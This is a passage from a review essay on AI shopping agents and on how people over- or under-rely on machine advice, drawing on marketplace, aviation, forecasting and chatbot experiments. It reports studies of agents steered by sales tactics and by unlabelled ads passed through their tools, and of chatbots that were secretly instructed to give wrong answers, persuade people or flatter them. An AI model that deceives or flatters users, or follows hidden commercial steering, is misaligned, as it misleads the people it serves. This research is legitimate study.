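Later tests of position alone are more favourable to agents. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents with data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low rank put them off less. Position affected their choices mainly when they were set to do little reasoning. In October, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found a bias towards the first option, which its agents picked in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the options. Agents are still arguably more thorough shoppers than their users, at least on a page that merely lists products in some order.

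In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces for things such as holiday lodging, groceries and second-hand goods. Every request had exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, countdowns and other signs of scarcity, and fees that appear late. Both versions had the same products at the same prices.

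Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral versions and 17.3% in the others. With little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general store, sponsored placement alone cut its success from 100% to 63.3%. With more reasoning, it reached 90.0% in that store even when all eight techniques were in use. But its success fell to zero when the store had 2,112 products on 88 pages. In all 50 attempts, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one.

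These are harsh conditions. The techniques always favoured products other than the best one, whereas a real sponsor sometimes sells what the customer needs, and the scoring gave no credit for choosing the second-best product. Few people would read 88 pages either, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Still, the result matters for anyone who delegates to get a wider search than they would do themselves.

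The researchers also found a partial remedy. They made the agent write down the user's goal before browsing and check its decision against that goal before paying. GPT-5.6 Sol then found the best of the 2,112 products 80% of the time. With the same routine, Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, reached only 4.2% on the easier tasks, so agents built on small models may remain easy to steer.

Ads can also reach an agent through the tools it uses, where the user can't see them. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, checked 101,363 public servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Such ads are rare for now, with only 0.57% of the servers showing any sign of advertising. But only 9.3% of the ads they collected carried a "sponsored" label, and about two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Even a label may not help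 the user, because it goes to the model, which may not pass it on.

### When the other side has a better agent

Even an agent that is loyal and free of advertising can lose to a more capable one. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first spent less than ten minutes interviewing each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then bargained over the company's chat system without human intervention. In the market whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

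Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold the same item, and paid $2.45 less when it bought. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent paid roughly 12% extra. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

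People who got worse prices didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices.

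The stronger model had its own failures. The agent that bought its user a snowboard he already owned was running on Opus.

The experiment has limits. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, the goods were cheap, and the traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. No group haggled in person, so nobody can say whether people would have got better prices than Haiku did. And the participants may have failed to notice a difference of two or three dollars because they didn't care about it, while someone buying a car would probably care about a difference in price.

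A Microsoft simulation suggests that speed could matter as well as skill. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, customers' agents looked for services such as restaurant meals among competing businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. If agents in real markets behave like that, restaurants will shift money from food to fast replies.

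### Agents with a duty of loyalty

The law has long addressed the principal-agent problem with a duty of loyalty. Lawyers, trustees and many others who act for someone owe that person this duty, which generally forbids them to take secret payments from the other side. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe similar duties, as "information fiduciaries", to the people whose data they hold. The idea suits an AI agent better than a search engine, because the agent acts for the user as well as holding their data. Under such a duty, a booking agent would have to rank hotels without regard to commission and tell the user about any payment the booking would bring in.

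Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company funded by advertising also has duties to its shareholders, so a promise of loyalty to users may hide the conflict without removing it. This seems right, but it mainly supports changing how agents earn money. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims and letting independent auditors inspect system prompts. Both measures would do more than another "Sponsored" label, since such labels hardly helped the people in their experiment.

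Regulators would find it difficult to enforce the duty from conversations alone. The headphone example shows that a biased agent can ask a reasonable question, get a true answer and follow it faithfully. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt warns that the usual remedies for disloyal agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly for systems that act very quickly and whose decisions are hard to interpret. But software is easier to test than a person. A regulator could send an agent the same request a thousand times, switch the commissions between two hotels at random, and see whether the agent tended to choose the hotel with the higher commission. Allouah and colleagues ran a similar test with labels, without needing to see inside the models.

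Pouryousef and colleagues want tools to mark each ad in a standard format that names the advertiser and gives the link's destination, so the user's app can show these details whatever the model writes. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that belong to users and deal with platforms on their behalf. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. Law and technology scholars argue in an article from the University at Buffalo (2026) that automated shopping could quietly harm consumers unless the law changes.

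Britain has required a strict form of loyalty from human financial advisers since the end of 2012, when it barred them from taking commission on the retail investments they recommend. Clients now pay for the advice themselves. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but regulators later worried that people with modest savings were going without advice because they wouldn't pay for it. AI agents could face the same problem, since the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed offered to pay very little for a travel service. In Ji and colleagues' model, a moderate limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than either no limit or a complete ban, because a ban also removes the money that pays for the free service.

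## How do researchers tell whether people rely too much on a machine?

A bad recommendation, whether biased or mistaken, does harm only if somebody follows it. Researchers began studying how often people follow bad advice from machines decades before AI agents existed, at first mainly with cockpit instruments and statistical forecasts. They usually ask people questions with known answers and make sure the machine gets some of them wrong. Counting how often people follow the machine overall isn't enough, because following it is sensible when it is right.

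### Measuring reliance

In the basic experiment, a person answers a question, sees a machine's recommendation and answers again. Researchers compare the two answers to see whether the recommendation changed the person's mind. If a traveller already wrongly believed that a museum opened on Mondays, a machine that gives the same answer hasn't misled them.

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 8 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. Their rate of overreliance is 8/20, or 40%, and their rate of underreliance is 8/80, or 10%. Researchers need both figures because a user could reduce overreliance to zero by rejecting everything, or underreliance to zero by accepting everything.

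When the answer is a number, people often move only part of the way towards the recommendation. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For example, a traveller guesses that a taxi from Lisbon airport will cost 30 euros, a machine estimates 20, and the traveller settles on 24. The weight of advice is (24 − 30)/(20 − 30) = 0.6. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure doesn't work if the first answer already matches the advice.

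A weight of 0.6 may be too high or too low, depending on how good the advice is. If the advice comes from one person who is as accurate as the user, and their mistakes are unrelated, the user will do best on average by averaging the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5. If the advice is the average of *n* such people's estimates, the best weight is *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 0.91 for ten people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews research showing that people move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice. So a low weight on a machine's advice may mostly reflect how people treat advice in general.

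### Why more checking isn't always better

A user who checks a machine's recommendations will catch some mistakes, but will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. Whether checking helps depends on how accurate the machine is.

The user in the first example catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 10% of right ones. Assume that every catch leads to a right choice and every false rejection to a wrong one. If the machine is right with probability *p*, the user's chance of choosing correctly is

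0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*

A user who accepts everything chooses correctly with probability *p*. Checking is better only when 0.6 + 0.3*p* is greater than *p*, so *p* must be below 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

| Machine's accuracy | Right choices if the user accepts everything | Right choices if the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 95% | 95% | 88.5% |

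More generally, if a machine is right a share *p* of the time, and a user catches a share *c* of its wrong recommendations but rejects a share *f* of its right ones, checking helps when *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *f*). With a machine that is right 95% of the time, a user who catches 60% of its mistakes benefits from checking only if they reject less than about 3% of its right answers. A checking habit that improved someone's choices with a weak machine can therefore make their choices worse with a stronger one.

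The assumption that users fix every error they catch is generous, because a user who spots a bad hotel may replace it with another bad one. If users fix only half of the errors they catch, the break-even accuracy falls to 75%.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally costly, and they often aren't. Suppose accepting a wrong booking, such as a non-refundable room in the wrong Naples, costs the traveller 400 euros, while rejecting a good hotel means settling for one worth 20 euros less to them. With the original rates, checking is worthwhile when 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 400 is greater than 0.1 × *p* × 20, which is true when the machine is right less than 99.2% of the time. The time spent checking would lower that figure, but it still makes sense to check an expensive, irreversible purchase from a very accurate agent.

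A user's catch rate can also change, because people tend to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. A rate measured with a poor machine may therefore not hold with a good one. The best-known evidence comes from aviation.

### Errors in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

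In one experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events in eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

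The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23% followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. People can therefore rely too much on an aid and still benefit from it, and taking the aid away to prevent errors of commission would have made the students worse at the task. But a student who obeyed the aid blindly would have got 88 events right, so the students added almost nothing to the aid's performance, even though they had perfectly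 accurate instruments in front of them.

Professional pilots make such errors too. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who received a false engine-fire alert shut the engine down. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. What people say about how carefully they would check a machine may therefore be a poor guide to what they do.

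Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person would help. The pairs made just as many errors. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left errors of omission unchanged. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts the person to check.

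Researchers call the more general failure to monitor a machine that usually works "complacency". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. In experiments by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, people noticed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability varied over time than when it stayed constant.

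This matters for AI agents because people often delegate a task when they are busy with something else. The students had to watch the screen that showed the gauges, but someone who lets an agent book a hotel while they are in a meeting may have no other information about the hotel in front of them.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the opposite error, neglecting or switching off useful automation, "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a job without considering how it will affect the people involved.

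False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in only 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, 10,000 checks will produce about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. About 91% of alarms will be false, even though the system is very accurate by most standards, so operators have an understandable reason to ignore them despite the danger.

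John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, rather than for high or low trust. They added that people should adjust their trust as a machine's ability varies, including from one function to another. For example, an agent might be right about prices 95% of the time but right about which restaurants its user will enjoy only 55% of the time. A user who thinks it is right 75% of the time about everything has the correct average, but will check too many prices and too few restaurant recommendations.

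How much people trust a machine can also differ from how much they rely on it. The students in Skitka's first experiment thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Although they trusted it less than it deserved, they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A survey of how much people trust an AI agent therefore can't establish how much they rely on it.

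### Why people abandon a machine that beats them

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and those of simple statistical formulas, on subjects such as academic success and parole violations. He concluded that the formulas generally did better, but many of the experts didn't want to use them.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) looked for a cause of this aversion in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people used application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants saw the model's results for 15 students, some made 15 predictions and saw their own results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or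 the model's for ten more students.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in themselves barely changed after they saw their own mistakes, even though these were larger than the model's. The average human error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and nearly twice as large when ranking American states by their number of airline passengers.

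Of the participants who saw both the model's and the human forecaster's results, 83% saw the model do better. Some people rejected the model even though they thought it was better than they were. In the largest study, among people who thought the model would rank more states exactly right than they would, 55% chose it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who hadn't seen it.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. People in that study who had seen no results expected it to get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got only about six. They also expected too much of people, who got only about two right. The model was still more accurate, so participants who rejected it earned smaller bonuses.

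Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Later experiments suggest that the obviousness of the mistake matters. People avoided a machine more after a blatant error than after an equally wrong but less noticeable one, and they also avoided a person who had made the blatant error. If this applies to AI agents, someone may permanently lose trust in an agent that recommends a hot spring that doesn't exist, but may trust it as much as before if it recommends ten slightly unsuitable hotels.

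### The opposite tendency

Other experiments found that people prefer a machine's advice. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm calculated that average. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The estimate was one pound below the correct answer, so the people who moved further towards it did better.

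The result held for less mechanical questions. When people predicted how songs would rank in the American charts, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it came from people. When they predicted how attractive and funny someone would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics to guess the outcome of the dating experiment, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

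This preference, which the researchers call algorithm appreciation, is different from overreliance. In another experiment, they told people that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice came from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. By the formula above, the best weights were 0.5 and 314/315, which is almost 1. Participants relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but they underweighted the algorithm's advice by much more.

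Seventy people who worked in American national security answered the weight question and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. These experts relied little on advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, they forecast less accurately than ordinary participants, who had relied on it more. Three forecasts are a small sample, but the experts' experience clearly didn't protect them from underreliance.

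The studies of aversion and appreciation are more consistent than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task with 403 people who hadn't seen any results. About 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. In the earlier studies, people who had seen no results also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People often start out willing to use a machine, are less willing when the alternative is their own judgement, and become even less willing after watching it make mistakes.

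### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers can measure whether a person with an AI system performs better than either would alone, instead of measuring reliance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most of these experiments predate today's language models, which researchers have since tested separately.

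The researchers compared results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding because a user may not know in advance whether they or the AI will do better.

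The results behind the average differed widely depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, combining the two beat the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments shows this especially clearly because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
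|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people rejected more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong ones, a net loss of 4 answers in every 100. With the birds, they had a net gain of 17 in every 100. The AI got 27 in 100 of the birds wrong, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes, and more if they also rejected any of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

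People who use an AI agent to make up for their own lack of knowledge, such as first-time visitors to Lisbon, have the most to gain from its recommendations but are badly placed to spot the wrong ones. They may get better results by accepting every recommendation than by checking them badly.

The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, there was an average gain (0.19), though it could have been due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no reliable difference on average.

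In nearly all the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. An alternative is to divide the work in advance, so that each does the part they are better at. For a hotel booking, the agent might compare prices and cancellation terms while the traveller decides how much quiet is worth. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

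Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the overall findings are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that a participant typically answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

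On average, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone when they got feedback (0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. This is plausibly because an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people can only learn which explanations to believe by finding out which answers were correct. But none of the experiments gave feedback to a random half of participants, so the difference may have some other cause. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

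### What decides whether people defer

Several differences between the experiments help explain why people follow machines in some and reject them in others. The forecasters who turned against a model had seen each of its mistakes next to the correct answer. The students in the flying task knew that their aid was imperfect, but they could discover a particular mistake only by looking at the gauges. People who don't check a machine see few of its errors, so they have little reason to start checking.

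Workload also affects how much people rely on a machine. The forecasters considered one case at a time, while the students had to control a joystick, watch gauges and follow a map. People with attention to spare can question the machine's suggestions, but when they are busy, accepting a suggestion is easiest, and they can do that without having decided that the machine deserves their trust.

How much people rely on a machine also depends on the kind of question. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to those of a recommendation system, and they consider it reasonable to trust a close friend over an unexplained algorithm on matters of taste. Participants in their own dating experiment favored the algorithm's advice, but they were predicting a stranger's taste. People may accept that a machine can predict what a stranger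 would like while doubting that it can do the same for them.

People who ask an AI agent to plan a trip are often busy, see few of the agent's mistakes, and have no correct answers to check its choices against, all of which probably encourage them to defer to it. But planning a trip is partly a matter of taste, which may make them more reluctant to defer. The experiments suggest that the same person could easily reject an agent's good advice about which restaurant to try and accept its bad advice about which airport to use.

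### When there is no right answer

Most of these experiments study advice on questions with known answers, and their measures depend on having those answers. Researchers can't count the wrong recommendations a traveller accepted without knowing which ones were wrong. Whether a hotel recommendation is wrong depends on the traveller's priorities, and the researcher may know no more about those than the agent does.

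People who delegate a choice usually haven't made one of their own first, so researchers can't calculate the weight of advice. They could ask for a first answer anyway, but that would change the behavior they are studying. People who have already chosen a hotel have a choice to defend and some idea of the alternatives, so they may well defer less than people who ask an agent before thinking about it.

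Researchers can partly get around this by having the agent recommend an option that is worse than another in every way the user cares about. If a hotel is more expensive, noisier and further from everything the traveller wants to see, accepting it is a mistake however they weigh price, quiet and location. This test would catch gross overreliance but miss the more common case in which the agent picks a reasonable hotel that suits somebody else's priorities.

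Researchers can also let the agent choose, then show the user the alternatives and see whether they want to switch. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they revealed which e-books were sponsored and let people choose again. But people may keep what they have out of inertia, or because the agent's choice has shaped what they think they want. So a low rate of switching is only weak evidence that the agent chose what they would have chosen themselves.

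## Do people defer too much to today's AI systems?

In recent experiments, people often accepted wrong answers from language models, but they also rejected many right ones. Researchers usually test this by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and counting how many errors people catch. Most of the chatbots in these experiments were wrong far more often than a current product is likely to be, so it is harder to judge how the results apply to someone using a current product to plan a trip.

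### Chatbots with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Following hidden instructions, it randomly gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

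People who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one, whether or not they consulted it on a given puzzle, solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

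Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Participants consulted the chatbot on about 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on those where they did.

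The same figures also show a benefit. If people behave the same way however accurate the chatbot is, and it is right with probability *p*, they will solve this percentage of the puzzles:

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

When *p* is above about 36%, this is more than the 45.8% that people managed alone. So participants did slightly better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one, even though they followed most of its mistakes.

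In another experiment, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. Because the same group got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. Money alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate.

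### What people learn from a chatbot's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Some then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer they assigned. The first four assigned answers were all correct for some students and all wrong for others. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to that answer.

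| | Chatbot was right four times | Chatbot was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). In an earlier experiment, which ended with a question that students were unsure about, about 90% of those without feedback switched to the chatbot's answer, whether it had been consistently right or consistently wrong. They did so even though they rated the consistently wrong chatbot as incorrect more often.

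People also seemed to trust the chatbot from the start. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues had some participants discuss the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant, without telling them which. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of those talking to GPT-5 changed their answer, compared with 50% of those talking to a person. Most participants worked out that GPT-5 was an AI, probably because it wrote long messages very quickly.

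These chatbots were instructed to persuade people, which ordinary assistants usually aren't. The experiments therefore show how much a model can influence people under such instructions, and probably overstate how far people follow a model that is simply mistaken.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors know much more about diagnosis than students know about physics puzzles, and they have professional reasons to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants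 consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Everyone in the trial had taken the training, which may have reduced the effect of the errors but clearly didn't eliminate it.

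Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they think is from one.

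### Why people accept wrong answers

Of the explanations researchers have proposed, experiments best support the idea that people mistake fluent writing for knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. For some participants, they varied the length of the explanation. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, just enough to state the answer and the model's confidence in it.

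Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance.

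The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time on the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to these probabilities, so that low-probability answers included "I am not sure", people got better at spotting doubtful answers. But their own answers did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

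Chatbots persuade people more through conversation than by just stating an answer. In the experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues gave some students only a one-line message naming the assigned answer. On the last question, 17% of these students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. But conversation also helped students recognise good arguments on the earlier questions. Among students who had a conversation, received no feedback and disagreed with the chatbot, 81% switched when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Students who saw only the one-line message were no more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one.

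People may also treat citations as proof. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links to sources increased people's trust in the answers, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. By contrast, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less, although one citation raised trust as much as five did. The results may differ because readers can see that a random source is irrelevant, while an invented link can look relevant until someone clicks on it. Both experiments randomised which citations people saw, so they isolate the effect of citations on trust, but neither measured whether people then made worse decisions.

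People may also defer to AI because checking its work takes effort, though this cause is harder to isolate. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people about 936 tasks they had done with AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. Many said their effort had shifted from producing the work to verifying it and fitting it to their needs.

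The survey relied on people's own accounts and didn't measure the quality of the AI's output. Someone who barely checks routine emails because the AI always gets them right is behaving sensibly. People may also decide that they trust the AI because they haven't found time to check it, rather than checking less because they trust it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A second trial with doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether easier checking would reduce deference. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based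 on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights made checking easier but also gave the doctors new information, so the trial doesn't show how much of the deference was due to the effort of checking.

Another suspected cause of excessive deference is that AI systems agree with the user. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but they didn't assign it at random, so it may have accompanied something else that worked. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) randomly assigned novices to solve problems with one of two chatbots, and the more flattering one misled them. Unlike the other chatbot, it praised users' thinking when they had a misconception, but its answers to them were also less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that such a chatbot does harm, but it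 can't separate the effect of the praise from that of the wrong answers.

### People who reject good advice

Overreliance and underreliance often occur in the same experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore underrelied on the system by rejecting 28% of its correct advice (20.8/75), and overrelied on it by accepting 61% of its wrong advice ((25 − 9.7)/25).

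If people had accepted all the advice, they would have been right 75% of the time. By rejecting some of it, they were right at most 63.9% of the time (75 − 20.8 + 9.7). So the 61% doesn't by itself show that they should have been more sceptical. By the break-even formula, rejecting advice this indiscriminately helps only when the system is right less than about 58% of the time. More detailed explanations changed how often participants followed the advice, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

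The participants tested by Steyvers and colleagues also lost accuracy by overruling the AI model. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time on multiple-choice questions. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions.

Experts can be especially reluctant to accept help from AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with the public on decisions about teaching. When participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation, tutors got wrong about 21% of the questions the AI had answered correctly, compared with about 13% for the public. The difference largely disappeared when the AI explained its answer in writing.

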